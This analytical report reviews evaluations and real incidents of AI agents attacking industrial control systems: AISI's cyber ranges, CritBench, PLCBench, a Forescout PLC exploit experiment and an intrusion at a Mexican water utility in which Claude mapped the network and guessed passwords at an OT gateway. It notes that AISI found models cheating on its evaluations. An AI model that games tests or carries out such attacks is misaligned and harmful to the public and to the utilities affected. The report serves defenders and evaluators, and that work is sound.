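In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI noted that the failure does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck in the IT part. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the company network but stalled on the IT steps of Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches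 Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10. No other model, including GPT-5.5, had completed Cooling Tower. The three completed runs count as autonomous because the agent chose its own steps after people set the goal and supplied the starting access.

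The April failure is weak evidence that segmentation works, because AISI's posts do not describe what separates the office computers from the control system in the range, and the model may have been stuck on something unrelated to the boundary. Without that description, the May result is weak evidence against segmentation, but it does show that an agent can get from an office computer to the end of an industrial scenario without help, at least in a simple setting.

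The figure of 3 in 10 is also imprecise, because a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly complete three of ten attempts. AISI wrote in July that it had found cheating, where a model gets credit without doing the task as intended, in all of its cyber evaluations. Its May post doesn't mention cheating in the Cooling Tower runs.

### Budgets, retries and missing defenders

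AISI gave each attempt on its ranges a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. An attempt ends when the budget runs out, so a capable agent can fail because its budget is too small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the company network on less than 30 million tokens, and that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced better scores.

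A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At that price, a criminal group could afford dozens of runs.

Extra tokens may help less as an agent gets closer to the machinery. AISI found that they helped most where an agent could check its own work, and suggested that the gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. An agent that enters a wrong password finds out at once and can try another. At the water works, an agent that changed the wrong value might have to wait an hour to see from the tank level that nothing had happened. AISI has not tested this on a plant, but it is a reason to expect faster progress in the office-network stages of an attack than in the physical stages.

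Cooling Tower was also an easy target in several respects:

- The network was small.
- The agent started with access to it, so it did not have to break in from the internet.
- Nobody was defending the network, and it had no defensive software.
- The agent paid no penalty for doing things that would have set off alarms.

The lack of defenders matters most, because an agent can fail without consequence and try again. An agent that succeeds 3 times in 10 has about a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. In a plant where someone watches the alerts, each failed attempt is also a chance to catch the intruder, and the first alert might end the whole campaign. A success rate from an undefended range therefore does not carry over directly to a defended plant. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

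Some real plants are not much better defended than the range. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, a week of spying went unnoticed. The range is a poor model of a large grid operator with a staffed security centre, but a fairer one of a town water works, which also has a small network and may have nobody reading its logs at night. Even at a water works, an attacker would have to gain the first foothold, which AISI gave to the agent.

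### Later models

The Cooling Tower results are old for this field. No post title on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 mentions a newer result on that range, or a first result on a range with defenders. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and live incident response, but in July its ranges still had no active defenders.

Newer models are much stronger at hacking in general. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, states that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, the model broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer it ran on. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest models at cyber tasks it had released so far. Neither company's announcement gives a score on an industrial range. These models are newer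 than the ones AISI tested in May, so the best models could now probably match or beat 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports more mixed results. In multi-step attack scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that test evading security tools, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's account, but the two companies probably define "hardened" differently.

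The evasion scores are the most useful of these numbers for a plant operator. If agents are improving much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, monitoring should stay useful longer than defences that rely on an attack being difficult. But the evasion tasks are only part of a set of 22, so one comparison between two models cannot settle whether this is happening. The tasks also come from ordinary computing, and hiding on a control network may be easier or harder.

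Attackers do not always have access to the best models. AISI found in July that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the same lag applied to Cooling Tower, an open-weight model would match the May result between September and December 2026. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

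### Reading a substation and operating one

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested agents on 81 tasks involving the equipment of a digital substation, where the devices that protect and switch the electricity supply communicate over a network. In 30 tasks the agent had to answer questions about configuration files, such as how many protection functions a device has. Another 30 used recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21 the agent worked with a live imitation of a substation device, and some of these required it to change something, such as the state of a circuit breaker.

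Five models attempted the tasks, with and without ready-made software tools for the industrial protocols. The table gives average success rates, and the first three columns of scores are for agents without these tools.

| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live device | Live device, with special tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 85% | 60% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 | 81% | 90% | 26% | 82% |
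| MiniMax M2.5 | 86% | 75% | 31% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 77% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 23% | 40% | 57% |

Without the tools, four of the five models were much better at reading than at dealing with a live device. They knew the vocabulary of the substation standard and could usually find out what a device contained. When they tried to change something, they often chose a value that only reports status, so nothing happened. Some models got stuck in loops when a device returned data in an unfamiliar form or failed without an error message. AISI suspects that this kind of poor feedback makes extra effort less useful.

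With the special tools (last column), GPT-5.1's score on the live device rose from 60% to 98% and Qwen3.5's from 26% to 82%. Keppler and colleagues write that agents had low success rates on the most harmful tasks, but that description fits the weaker models and the runs without tools better than it fits GPT-5.1's 98%. Much of the apparent lack of skill was a lack of tools, which somebody has to build only once. CritBench suggests that unfamiliar protocols, one of the main barriers at the third of the five stages (usable communication with a controller), are less of an obstacle than they seem.

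The test does not reach the fourth stage. The live device was a software simulation that controlled no actual electricity, and an agent passed if the device's stored state changed. The agent's instructions named the target and granted it access, so it did not have to find the device or get past a boundary. All five models are now well behind the best available. Keppler and colleagues plan to move some of the tasks to real hardware, where each manufacturer's equipment has its own quirks.

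One group of tasks does bear on segmentation. The agents had to study a substation's configuration files and identify, among other things, any protection relay connected to two network segments that should be isolated. Such a relay is a way around the boundary, like the controller with a built-in modem at the smaller Polish plant. An operator could have an agent check its files for these devices, which is tedious work for a person. An intruder with stolen files could do the same, so the files belong inside the protected zones rather than in a shared office folder.

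### One adapted attack and one ruined controller

In an experiment published in September 2026, Forescout's researchers used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an attack that already worked on one PLC to a related PLC. The adapted attack let them run their own code on the second device.

Claude needed a lot of help. A researcher steered it away from dead ends and false leads, and worked with it on parts of the PLC's software it could not understand alone. Several sessions failed, and the team switched to a stronger version of Claude partway through. The final stage cost $535.74 in computing and took a session of 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. These figures exclude the earlier stages and the researcher's time. Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have done the job sooner and more cheaply without AI.

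The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack so that they could control the PLC remotely. One of its attempts permanently ruined the PLC.

An attacker who wanted to steer a process quietly would regard a dead controller as a failure, and it would also alert the plant, as the malfunctioning malware did at Petro Rabigh. But it would satisfy an attacker who wanted only to stop the plant, and the Polish attackers ruined controllers on purpose. An agent's clumsiness therefore reduces the threat only from attackers with precise aims, and a well-funded group can buy spare controllers to practise on.

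Forescout benefits if operators worry about new attacks, but its account is believable, partly because it reports so much that went wrong. The experiment involved one researcher and one target, and it used Claude Opus 4.6, which had already performed worse than Mythos Preview on AISI's ranges. Agents probably need less help now.

Forescout advises operators not to ignore a flaw just because it looks hard to exploit. Plants that cannot install updates quickly would then have to rely more on the network boundary. The experiment cannot show whether the boundary would stop an attack, because the researchers gave Claude direct access to the PLC from the start.

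### The missing comparison

None of these tests compared a well-separated network with a poorly separated one. AISI reported results for a single Cooling Tower network, which don't show how much harder a better boundary would have made the attack. In CritBench and the Forescout experiment, the agent had no boundary to cross. *PLCBench* doesn't measure the effect of separation either, because it covers what agents can do to a process once they can reach its controller.

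*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a design that comes closer. An AI attacker pursues the same objectives from the same entry point, once in an ordinary range and once in a range where AI defenders change the network during the attack. Comparing the two runs isolates the effect of the defenders. Researchers could test segmentation the same way by changing the boundary instead of adding defenders.

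Researchers could build the same imitation water works four times, with a flat network, a firewall, a buffer network with monitored remote access, and a unidirectional gateway. In each version, the same agent would start from the same computer in the billing office with the same token budget. The researchers would count how many attempts reached the PLC, to see whether each boundary stops the agent, and record how long each attempt took and how many alerts came before the agent crossed the boundary. Adding a second pumping station would show whether the boundary limited the damage after a break-in. Half of the runs should include defenders, since a firewall that slows an agent by six hours may help a great deal if someone is on duty but hardly at all otherwise.

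Ten attempts on each network would be too few. Suppose the agent completed 3 of 10 attempts on the flat network and none of 10 behind the firewall. If the two networks were equally hard, all three successes would fall on the flat one by chance about one time in ten. With 9 successes in 30 attempts against none in 30, that probability would fall to about one in a thousand. Thirty attempts on each of four networks would cost roughly $10,000 at the price AISI paid for Opus runs, though building the networks and staffing the defence would cost far more.

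The networks would also need the flaws that real ones have. No experiment is needed to show that a perfectly installed gateway blocks commands from the office, but nobody has measured how quickly an agent finds the supplier's remote link, a password shared by the whole shift, or a modem that someone added later. Including each flaw in only some runs would show operators which ones weaken protection the most. The researchers would have to keep the networks unchanged and repeat the comparison as models improve, since a newer version of the same model succeeded on Cooling Tower about a month after the earlier version failed.

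## A laboratory test of AI agents on physical processes

An agent that changes a value in a PLC may have no effect on the plant. CritBench's agents, for example, altered values that only report status. PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, tests whether an agent that starts with network access to a controller can work out, without human help, how to push the physical process into a harmful state and hold it there. This is the fourth of the five stages, where Assante and Lee expected process knowledge to be the main obstacle. Zhou and colleagues know of no earlier test that combined an autonomous agent, real controllers and an independent check on the physical result.

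### What the agents had to find out

The controllers were commercial PLCs, but the plants attached to them were simulated. Ten times a second, a computer sent the PLC the state of a simulated tank or heater as sensor readings, collected the PLC's commands and calculated their effect. This arrangement, called hardware in the loop, keeps the real controller's quirks without risking damage to physical equipment.

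Each agent received the controller's network address, a short description of the process, a harmful objective such as keeping a tank too full, and a limited view of the process's current state. It also had a computer with programming tools and public software for communicating with industrial controllers. Zhou and colleagues withheld the control program, the protocol the controller used and the meaning of its stored values. The agent had 100 actions and an hour to find out what it needed.

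PLCBench's rules barred agents from reprogramming, stopping or restarting the controller. The attackers at the smaller Polish heat and power plant halted a turbine by stopping its controllers, which takes little knowledge of the physical process. Barring that method makes PLCBench a good test of process knowledge, but its success rates probably understate how easily an agent could shut a plant down.

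Five models each attempted four processes on four controllers three times, for a total of 240 runs. Before the runs began, each of the 16 pairings of controller and process had to pass two checks. The simulated plant had to run normally for an hour without interference, and a script with access to the hidden details had to reach the harmful objective. These checks ruled out a broken test rig as the reason for an agent's failure and ensured that every agent faced a solvable problem. The agents' instructions stated that the problem was solvable and urged them to keep trying after recoverable errors, which is more encouragement than an intruder at a real plant would get.

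Zhou and colleagues judged how far each run got by applying fixed rules to separate records of the network traffic, the changes inside the PLC and the state of the simulated process. They ignored what the agents claimed to have achieved.

### Where the runs stopped

| Milestone | Runs that reached it | Lost since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service on the network | 191 | 49 |
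| Read valid data | 142 | 49 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful objective for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Just under a third of the runs succeeded. Of those that failed, 98 never got valid data from the controller, and 62 changed a relevant value but could not hold the objective. Very few got valid data but failed to change a relevant value, partly because Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left the controllers open to changes. A plant that uses passwords and key switches would presumably stop more intruders at that stage.

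Nearly all the early failures were on two of the four controllers. On each of those, only 12 of 60 runs read any data, compared with 118 of 120 on the other two combined. Each controller had its own protocol, software and connection procedure, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Zhou and colleagues stress that an awkward set-up is not a form of access control. It would not delay an agent that already knew the procedure.

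The later failures depended more on the process.

| Simulated process | Harmful objective | Changed a relevant value | Held the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level too high | 34 runs | 25 runs |
| Heater | Temperature too high | 36 runs | 20 runs |
| Heated tank | Level and temperature too high together | 34 runs | 19 runs |
| Four connected tanks | One tank too full while another stays at an ordinary level | 33 runs | 11 runs |

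With the heater and the heated tank, agents usually disturbed the process but could not keep it disturbed, because the control program kept correcting it. Many agents failed earlier with the four tanks. Each pump feeds two tanks, so an agent that fills one also changes others, and 14 of the 33 runs never produced even a five-second disturbance.

### One model far ahead of the others

| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Pairings with at least one success, out of 16 | Pairings with three successes in three runs |
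|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The overall success rate of 31% obscures the most important result, which is that process knowledge was hardly a barrier for the best model, GPT-5.5, on these four plants. Once it had changed a relevant value, GPT-5.5 held the harmful objective in 38 of 40 runs, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. Eight of its ten failures came before it had read any data, so its remaining difficulty was mostly in getting a controller to respond.

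GPT-5.5 succeeded every time in only 9 of the 16 pairings, so it was less reliable than its average suggests. This would matter to an attacker with one chance at one particular plant, but much less to one who can try many plants or keep retrying undetected.

Zhou and colleagues counted explicit refusals as failures and did not publish how many there were, so a cautious model could look less capable than it is. Refusals at the start of a run were probably rare, because the task description was the same for every controller apart from the address, and on three of the four controllers 179 of 180 runs found the service. A model that objected to the task would presumably have refused on those controllers too. Refusals later in a run are harder to rule out, but most of the late failures on the three harder processes ended only when the agent ran out of actions or time.

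GPT-5.5 had achieved 28 of its 38 successes by the fiftieth action, when no other model had more than seven. The slower models were still succeeding after the fiftieth action, but runs were limited to 100 actions. AISI's finding that agents keep improving with more tokens suggests that some would have done better with a longer run.

### A common interface and better readings

Zhou and colleagues then made each of the two difficult parts easier in turn. To test the interface, they replaced the four physical PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol for all four processes. All 60 runs changed a relevant value, compared with 137 of 240 with the physical PLCs. Half then held the objective, up from 31%.

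The whole gain came from the early stages. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, 50% succeeded with the common interface and 55% with the physical controllers, so easier communication did not help agents control the process. The software controller differed from the physical ones in more than its protocol, and a few runs used slightly different versions of the models. But these differences are unlikely to explain a jump to 60 out of 60, which also agrees with CritBench, where ready-made tools removed most of the same difficulty.

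The other experiment gave agents more information about the process: intermediate physical quantities, the state of the control loop, and short summaries of recent readings. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the two controllers that had caused little trouble and on three processes, leaving out the single tank. They compared 90 runs with the extra information against 90 matching runs without it. Agents changed a relevant value about equally often in both sets, but among the runs where they did, the share that went on to hold the objective was 64.0% with the extra information and 44.2% without it.

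GPT-5.5 did not contribute to that increase because it had already succeeded in all 18 of its runs without the extra readings. The other four models improved from 20 successes in 72 runs to 39. They improved most on the heated tank, from 7 successes in 24 runs to 18, but only from 3 to 6 on the four connected tanks. Good readings can therefore make up for part of the gap between a weak model and a strong one, which is a problem for a plant that counts on its attackers having only weak models.

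At the water works, the equivalent intruder could see the flow into the tank, the pump's speed and the last hour of levels as well as the present level. The historian normally holds all of this, and if a plant copies the data to an office system for maintenance planning, anyone who breaks into that system can read it. The readings alone would not let the intruder move the water. Every agent in PLCBench could also change values in the controller, so the experiment does not show how much fuller readings would help an attacker who cannot.

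### Limits on one quantity at a time

In all four simulated plants, code inside the PLC overrode other commands when a reading passed a limit, and the rules forbade agents to alter that code. Agents still reached their objectives, mostly because the code checked each quantity separately and could miss harmful combinations of readings that were each within their limits.

When the level in the heated tank passed its limit, the program correctly shut the inlet and opened the drain, but it left the heater as it was. Nothing in the program treated a high level and a high temperature together as a danger. In the four-tank plant, the protection reacted when an upper tank was close to overflowing, but the harmful state was an imbalance between tanks, which could occur at much lower levels. An engineer who checked each limit separately would find nothing wrong in either plant.

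The two simpler plants, which account for 45 of the 75 successes, are less convincing as examples of harm. Zhou and colleagues defined the harmful range as beginning somewhat below the protective limit, so an agent could succeed by holding the process between the start of that range and the limit. An engineer who chooses a limit normally accepts the states just beneath it, at least for a while. Keeping the town's tank a little fuller than usual for half a minute would harm nobody. The other 30 successes, against combined conditions, are better evidence that an agent could cause a state the designers would have wanted to prevent, although none of the four simulations models damage to equipment.

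None of the plants had an independent safety system. The protective code ran in the same controller the agent was manipulating and relied on the same stored readings as the rest of the program, so one false reading could cause errors in both. PLCBench therefore provides no evidence that an agent could get past a separate SIS, a relief valve or the float in the water tank.

A separate system would not necessarily have stopped the agents either. A second device with its own sensors, but with the same limits on the same single quantities, would not have responded while an agent held the heated tank in its harmful combination. Separation prevents tampering, but the device can respond to dangerous combinations only if a review like the one Marszal proposes identifies them.

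Zhou and colleagues make four proposals based on where runs stopped, but did not test any of them. One is that a plant should guard harmful regions as well as extreme values, with independent equipment where the consequences justify the cost. They also recommend that plants accept connections to engineering services only from approved computers and watch for failed attempts. Their data show why watching might work. On one controller, 48 runs found the service but never read any data, and 40 of these kept trying until they had used all 100 actions. An operator who looked at the logs would almost certainly notice that many failed connections.

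Another proposal is to have controllers check each change against the current state of the process and refuse, for instance, to start filling a tank that is already nearly full. This puts the check at the right step, since 137 of the 142 agents that could read data went on to change something relevant. But operators sometimes need to do unusual things in an emergency, and someone has to write the rules for every plant.

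The last proposal is to separate access to detailed readings from permission to make changes, so that staff who need to see the process are not automatically able to change it. A unidirectional gateway does this in hardware for the office network. It is harder inside the plant, because the same operator screen usually displays readings and accepts changes.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest that defenders could detect and respond to an attack at the stage reached by the 40 runs that disturbed a process for five seconds but never held the objective for thirty. They did not measure how long defenders would have. An operator might have very little time in a simulation that moves from normal to harmful in minutes, while a large real tank could take hours to fill.

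### Is missing knowledge only "eroding friction"?

From these results, Zhou and colleagues conclude that complicated protocols, undocumented values and limited knowledge of the target slow agents down but do not stop them. They call these obstacles "eroding friction" and advise against treating them as lasting security boundaries.

The opposite view has had credible support for years. In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" for understanding how a system safely delivers its service. On a small testbed, they showed that an attacker would have to combine information from the controllers, the operator screens and the historian to gain this understanding, because no single device held all of it. Even a control program copied from a PLC could lack the engineers' notes explaining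 it. They doubted that an attacker with few resources and only public tools could manipulate a process precisely without being noticed. Help Net Security makes a similar argument from the food plant's wrecked compressors.

PLCBench undercuts part of this argument, because its agents did not need to collect documents. They changed a value, watched the process and used the result to choose the next change. Half of GPT-5.5's successes came within 38 actions. A human attacker could learn the same way, but would need patience and some familiarity with several makers' equipment, both of which the agent had.

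However, Zhou and colleagues had already decided which state of the plant was harmful and confirmed that an agent could reach it. The agents in PLCBench therefore didn't have to work out how the system fails, which is one of the questions Green and colleagues expected an attacker to answer. The intruder at the Israeli food producer apparently had to know what would ruin a compressor, which is different from finding out which stored value moves a valve. The experiment does not show whether an agent that can do the second can also do the first.

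The plants were also small and well known. The four-tank process, for example, is based on laboratory apparatus that a control engineer described in a journal in 2000, so its equations may well have been in the models' training data. A refinery unit has far more interacting parts, and many of its peculiarities are unpublished. PLCBench is therefore much stronger evidence that general engineering knowledge is no longer scarce than that knowledge of a particular plant is easy to acquire.

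The agents also had reliable status readings, which came straight from the simulation and stayed accurate whatever an agent did to the controller. An intruder in a real plant would have to find suitable readings and decide whether to trust them. In a supplementary set of runs with the four tanks and the software controller, Zhou and colleagues gave agents only coarse readings. Agents succeeded in 3 of those 12 runs, compared with 5 of 15 with the standard readings, but there were too few runs to show whether poorer information would have hindered the agents.

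PLCBench had no operators watching the process, which may matter more than any of this. Learning by experiment leaves traces in the process itself. Among runs that disturbed the process, the median disturbance came at the 26th action, and the median success came at the 42nd, so a typical agent was pushing the plant out of its normal range for some time before it succeeded. Green and colleagues pointed out that an attacker cannot hide a physical change by deleting log files. To avoid a quick response, the attacker would also have to falsify the operators' screens, which requires even more knowledge of the system. PLCBench did not ask its agents to hide anything. CERT Polska credits the operators' prompt response with keeping the interruption short at the smaller Polish plant.

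An agent that lacks plant-specific knowledge may thus have to choose between searching quietly for documents in the office network, as the Polish attackers did, which is slow, and experimenting on the live process, which is fast but could set off an alarm. Experimenting may not be risky at all at a site with no night staff. At a site with an alert control room, ignorance of the process could still be a serious obstacle, because operators could notice the attacker's experiments.

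The word "eroding" also implies change over time, but PLCBench took only one measurement. Models available in the same period ranged from 5 successes to 38, which shows how much the barrier depends on the model, but only a repeat with later models could show how fast it is falling. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025 to reconstruct attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. By their own estimate, the work took three hours instead of several weeks. Experts had built special tools for the model beforehand, so this shows how AI can speed up people who already understand a plant, not that a novice could have done the same.

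Human attackers are also closing the gap. SANS describes groups that have moved from broad scans of industrial networks towards working out how commands travel through a plant and affect its equipment. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) predicts that AI tools will soon make up for the difference between today's ordinary attackers and the specialists of the past, partly because industrial firms are increasingly putting their own problems to public models. This is a security company's forecast, but GPT-5.5's score of 38 out of 40 makes it easier to believe, and several stronger models have come out since.

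Some researchers already assume that the attacker understands the physical process. *RISK* (2026), a method for auditing plants for attacks that operators would notice too late to recover from, makes this assumption, as does the Idaho method. Unlike the Idaho method, *RISK* also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the control program, the detection and recovery procedures or the safety protection. An owner who assumes that the attacker understands the process has to check that these protections really are out of reach, because the plant's security then depends on them.

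Defenders also have to rely more on the network boundary, which PLCBench did not include. The successes that Zhou and colleagues describe as end-to-end attacks are end-to-end only if the attack begins at the PLC.

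## AI use in real intrusions

The agents in PLCBench started with a connection to the controller. In January 2026, an intruder at a Mexican water utility started in the office network and had AI models do much of the technical work from there. The attempt to reach the plant got no further than a login page. This intrusion is the best-documented case of AI being used at the boundary between an office and a plant. Campaigns against American controllers later in the year did far more physical harm, but the evidence that AI contributed to them is much weaker.

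### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the operation, including evidence that the intruder had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of it. One victim was the utility that provides water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos to help investigate that intrusion, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the investigation.

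Dragos analysed more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. This is unusually good evidence, because investigators normally have only the traces on a victim's computers and can seldom tell from a script found there who or what wrote it. CERT Polska, for example, had to rely on oddities in the code.

After getting into the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude planned the work, wrote the tools, and revised them when they failed. The GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in structured Spanish. Claude's main program grew to 17,000 lines in 49 modules, all based on publicly documented techniques. Another program, for remotely controlling compromised computers, went from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

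Dragos found no sign that the intruder had set out to target industrial equipment or knew much about it. But Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Within hours of the intruder gaining access to the office network, Claude had correctly judged that the gateway probably led towards the control systems and rated it an important target. Claude then read the vendor's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically in large numbers. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had entered the operational technology (OT) network.

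The operation was AI-assisted, because a person chose to break in and gave Claude its task. Dragos uses stronger terms on the download page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, which describes an AI that "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted" industrial control systems. Claude seems to have picked out the gateway unprompted, but this target was a server between the office and the plant, and there is no evidence that Claude ever communicated with a PLC.

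### The barrier that held

The password was a more important defense here than segmentation. Any boundary between the office and the plant had an opening at the gateway, because a computer on the office network could load the gateway's login page, leaving only a single password to protect it.

The password alone may not explain why the intruder got no further. Dragos does not describe what lay behind the login, so a firewall between the gateway and the controllers might have stopped the intruder even if the password had failed. The intruder, who had come for data and found plenty, may also have lost interest. The safest conclusion is that the password withstood one kind of attack for as long as the intruder kept trying.

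Dragos's account does not support claims that a data diode stopped the attack. It mentions no diode at the utility. A diode that let data out to the office would have blocked the intruder only if they had tried to send something back into the plant, and the logins failed before that point.

The password held even though AI agents are well suited to the tedious work of guessing, because persistence helps only if the right password is on the list. A random password of twelve letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and an attacker trying a thousand a second would need roughly a hundred billion years to go through them all. A better model cannot shorten that much, though it might find the password in somebody's email. A unique password also protected the operator-screen computers at some of the Polish sites.

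A better boundary would have made the password matter less. With the buffer network that NCSC recommends, an intruder on the manager's laptop at the water works would find the tank levels but no page for changing them. The utility might also have caught the attempt, because many failed logins are easy to notice if someone is monitoring them. Dragos describes no alarm, and the attempt became known because Gambit recovered the intruder's material.

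### American controllers since March

Other attackers reached controllers in the United States that were badly configured and open to the internet, so they had no segmentation to cross. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in April and updated in July, seven US agencies attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran. They think it escalated in response to the hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. Since at least March, the group has disrupted PLCs in water, energy and local government.

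The attackers copied the programs from the controllers, changed or deleted parts of them, and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some of the changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without warning anyone. At one victim, the altered program kept the equipment's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. This suggests the attackers understood the program to some degree, since they could have erased it if they only wanted to stop the equipment.

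As in PLCBench, the protective code was in the controller that the attackers had reached. An attacker who reached the controller at the town's tank could remove the program's upper limit and silence its alarm, but the float would still shut off the pump. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but do not suggest that the attackers defeated an independent safety system.

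Their description of the attackers' methods does not include AI. The group used rented servers and the controller makers' own engineering software. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which summarises later research by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, an Iran-linked group spent January 2025 to July 2026 assembling the servers and software to reach exposed controllers from several makers. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, the group compromised at least 75 devices. It was then known for putting slogans on operators' screens.

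One of the group's servers gained tools for another type of industrial system each month from March to June 2026. AI might explain that pace, because a model can help a person learn unfamiliar software quickly, but more staff or a wartime deadline would explain it just as well.

### The summer attacks on water utilities

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued with EPA on 30 July, describes attacks reported by water utilities in at least seven US states since 27 July. The attackers took over controllers that were open to the internet and locked the utilities out of them. Staff could no longer monitor the connected equipment and in some cases could not control it. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites.

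Some of the attacks had physical effects. Utilities reported flooding and lost pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities had issued boil-water notices and some had switched to manual operation. The attacks affected technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* credits plant staff with isolating the affected systems and preventing major risks to public health.

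The most quoted figure, more than 100, is CISA's count of targeted systems that were exposed to the internet. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls them utilities in its headline, but one utility may own several systems. Targeted systems were not necessarily damaged. The usual target was a PLC wired directly to a cellular modem, the arrangement CISA had warned water utilities about in its July bulletin.

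The harm to a utility depended on what the controller did and whether staff could take over by hand. A water utility that lost a controller used only for monitoring would have to send someone to read the tank level, while one that lost the pump's controller could run out of water if nobody knew how to start the pump manually. The FBI now advises utilities to practise manual operation and to leave each controller's key switch in the position that blocks changes. It also warns staff to check the program before turning the key, because the switch would otherwise lock in whatever the attackers had left.

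The attackers didn't need AI for any of this, because the boundary was missing and locking the owner out of a controller takes no knowledge of how water moves through a town. Similar network set-ups also explain the scale of the wave. The FBI pointed out that outside suppliers had given them to several victims, so a method that worked at one could work at others.

Iran is the main suspect, although the FBI's notice names no attacker. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, reported that an industry memo on the Minnesota attacks mentioned Iran without presenting direct evidence. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, attributes the attacks to Iran and says they were months in the making, but relies on press reports and the judgement of colleagues at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Unit 42's work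 gives the attribution firmer support because it shows an Iran-linked group preparing to reach this kind of target, but it doesn't establish who carried out the late-July wave.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The clearest official statement that attackers are using AI against PLCs is NSA's *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (19 August 2026). In it, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI and public information about the controllers to write exploitation scripts, which they disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers look for devices that are exposed to the internet or insufficiently segmented, run old software, or have weak or default passwords.

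The agencies believe that the attackers are doing reconnaissance and building up their capabilities. They describe the attackers reading and changing stored data in controllers, which would put the attackers at the third of the five stages. The agencies list accidents, damaged equipment and long stoppages among the possible consequences, but do not report that any of these has happened. They also do not name the attackers or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

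The advisory also makes a strong claim about what AI changes, namely that it is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to build working attack tools. The agencies give no measurements. The claim is plausible for someone starting from nothing, but Forescout accepted that its own researcher might have worked faster without Claude. (That experiment aimed at something harder than most exposed controllers require.)

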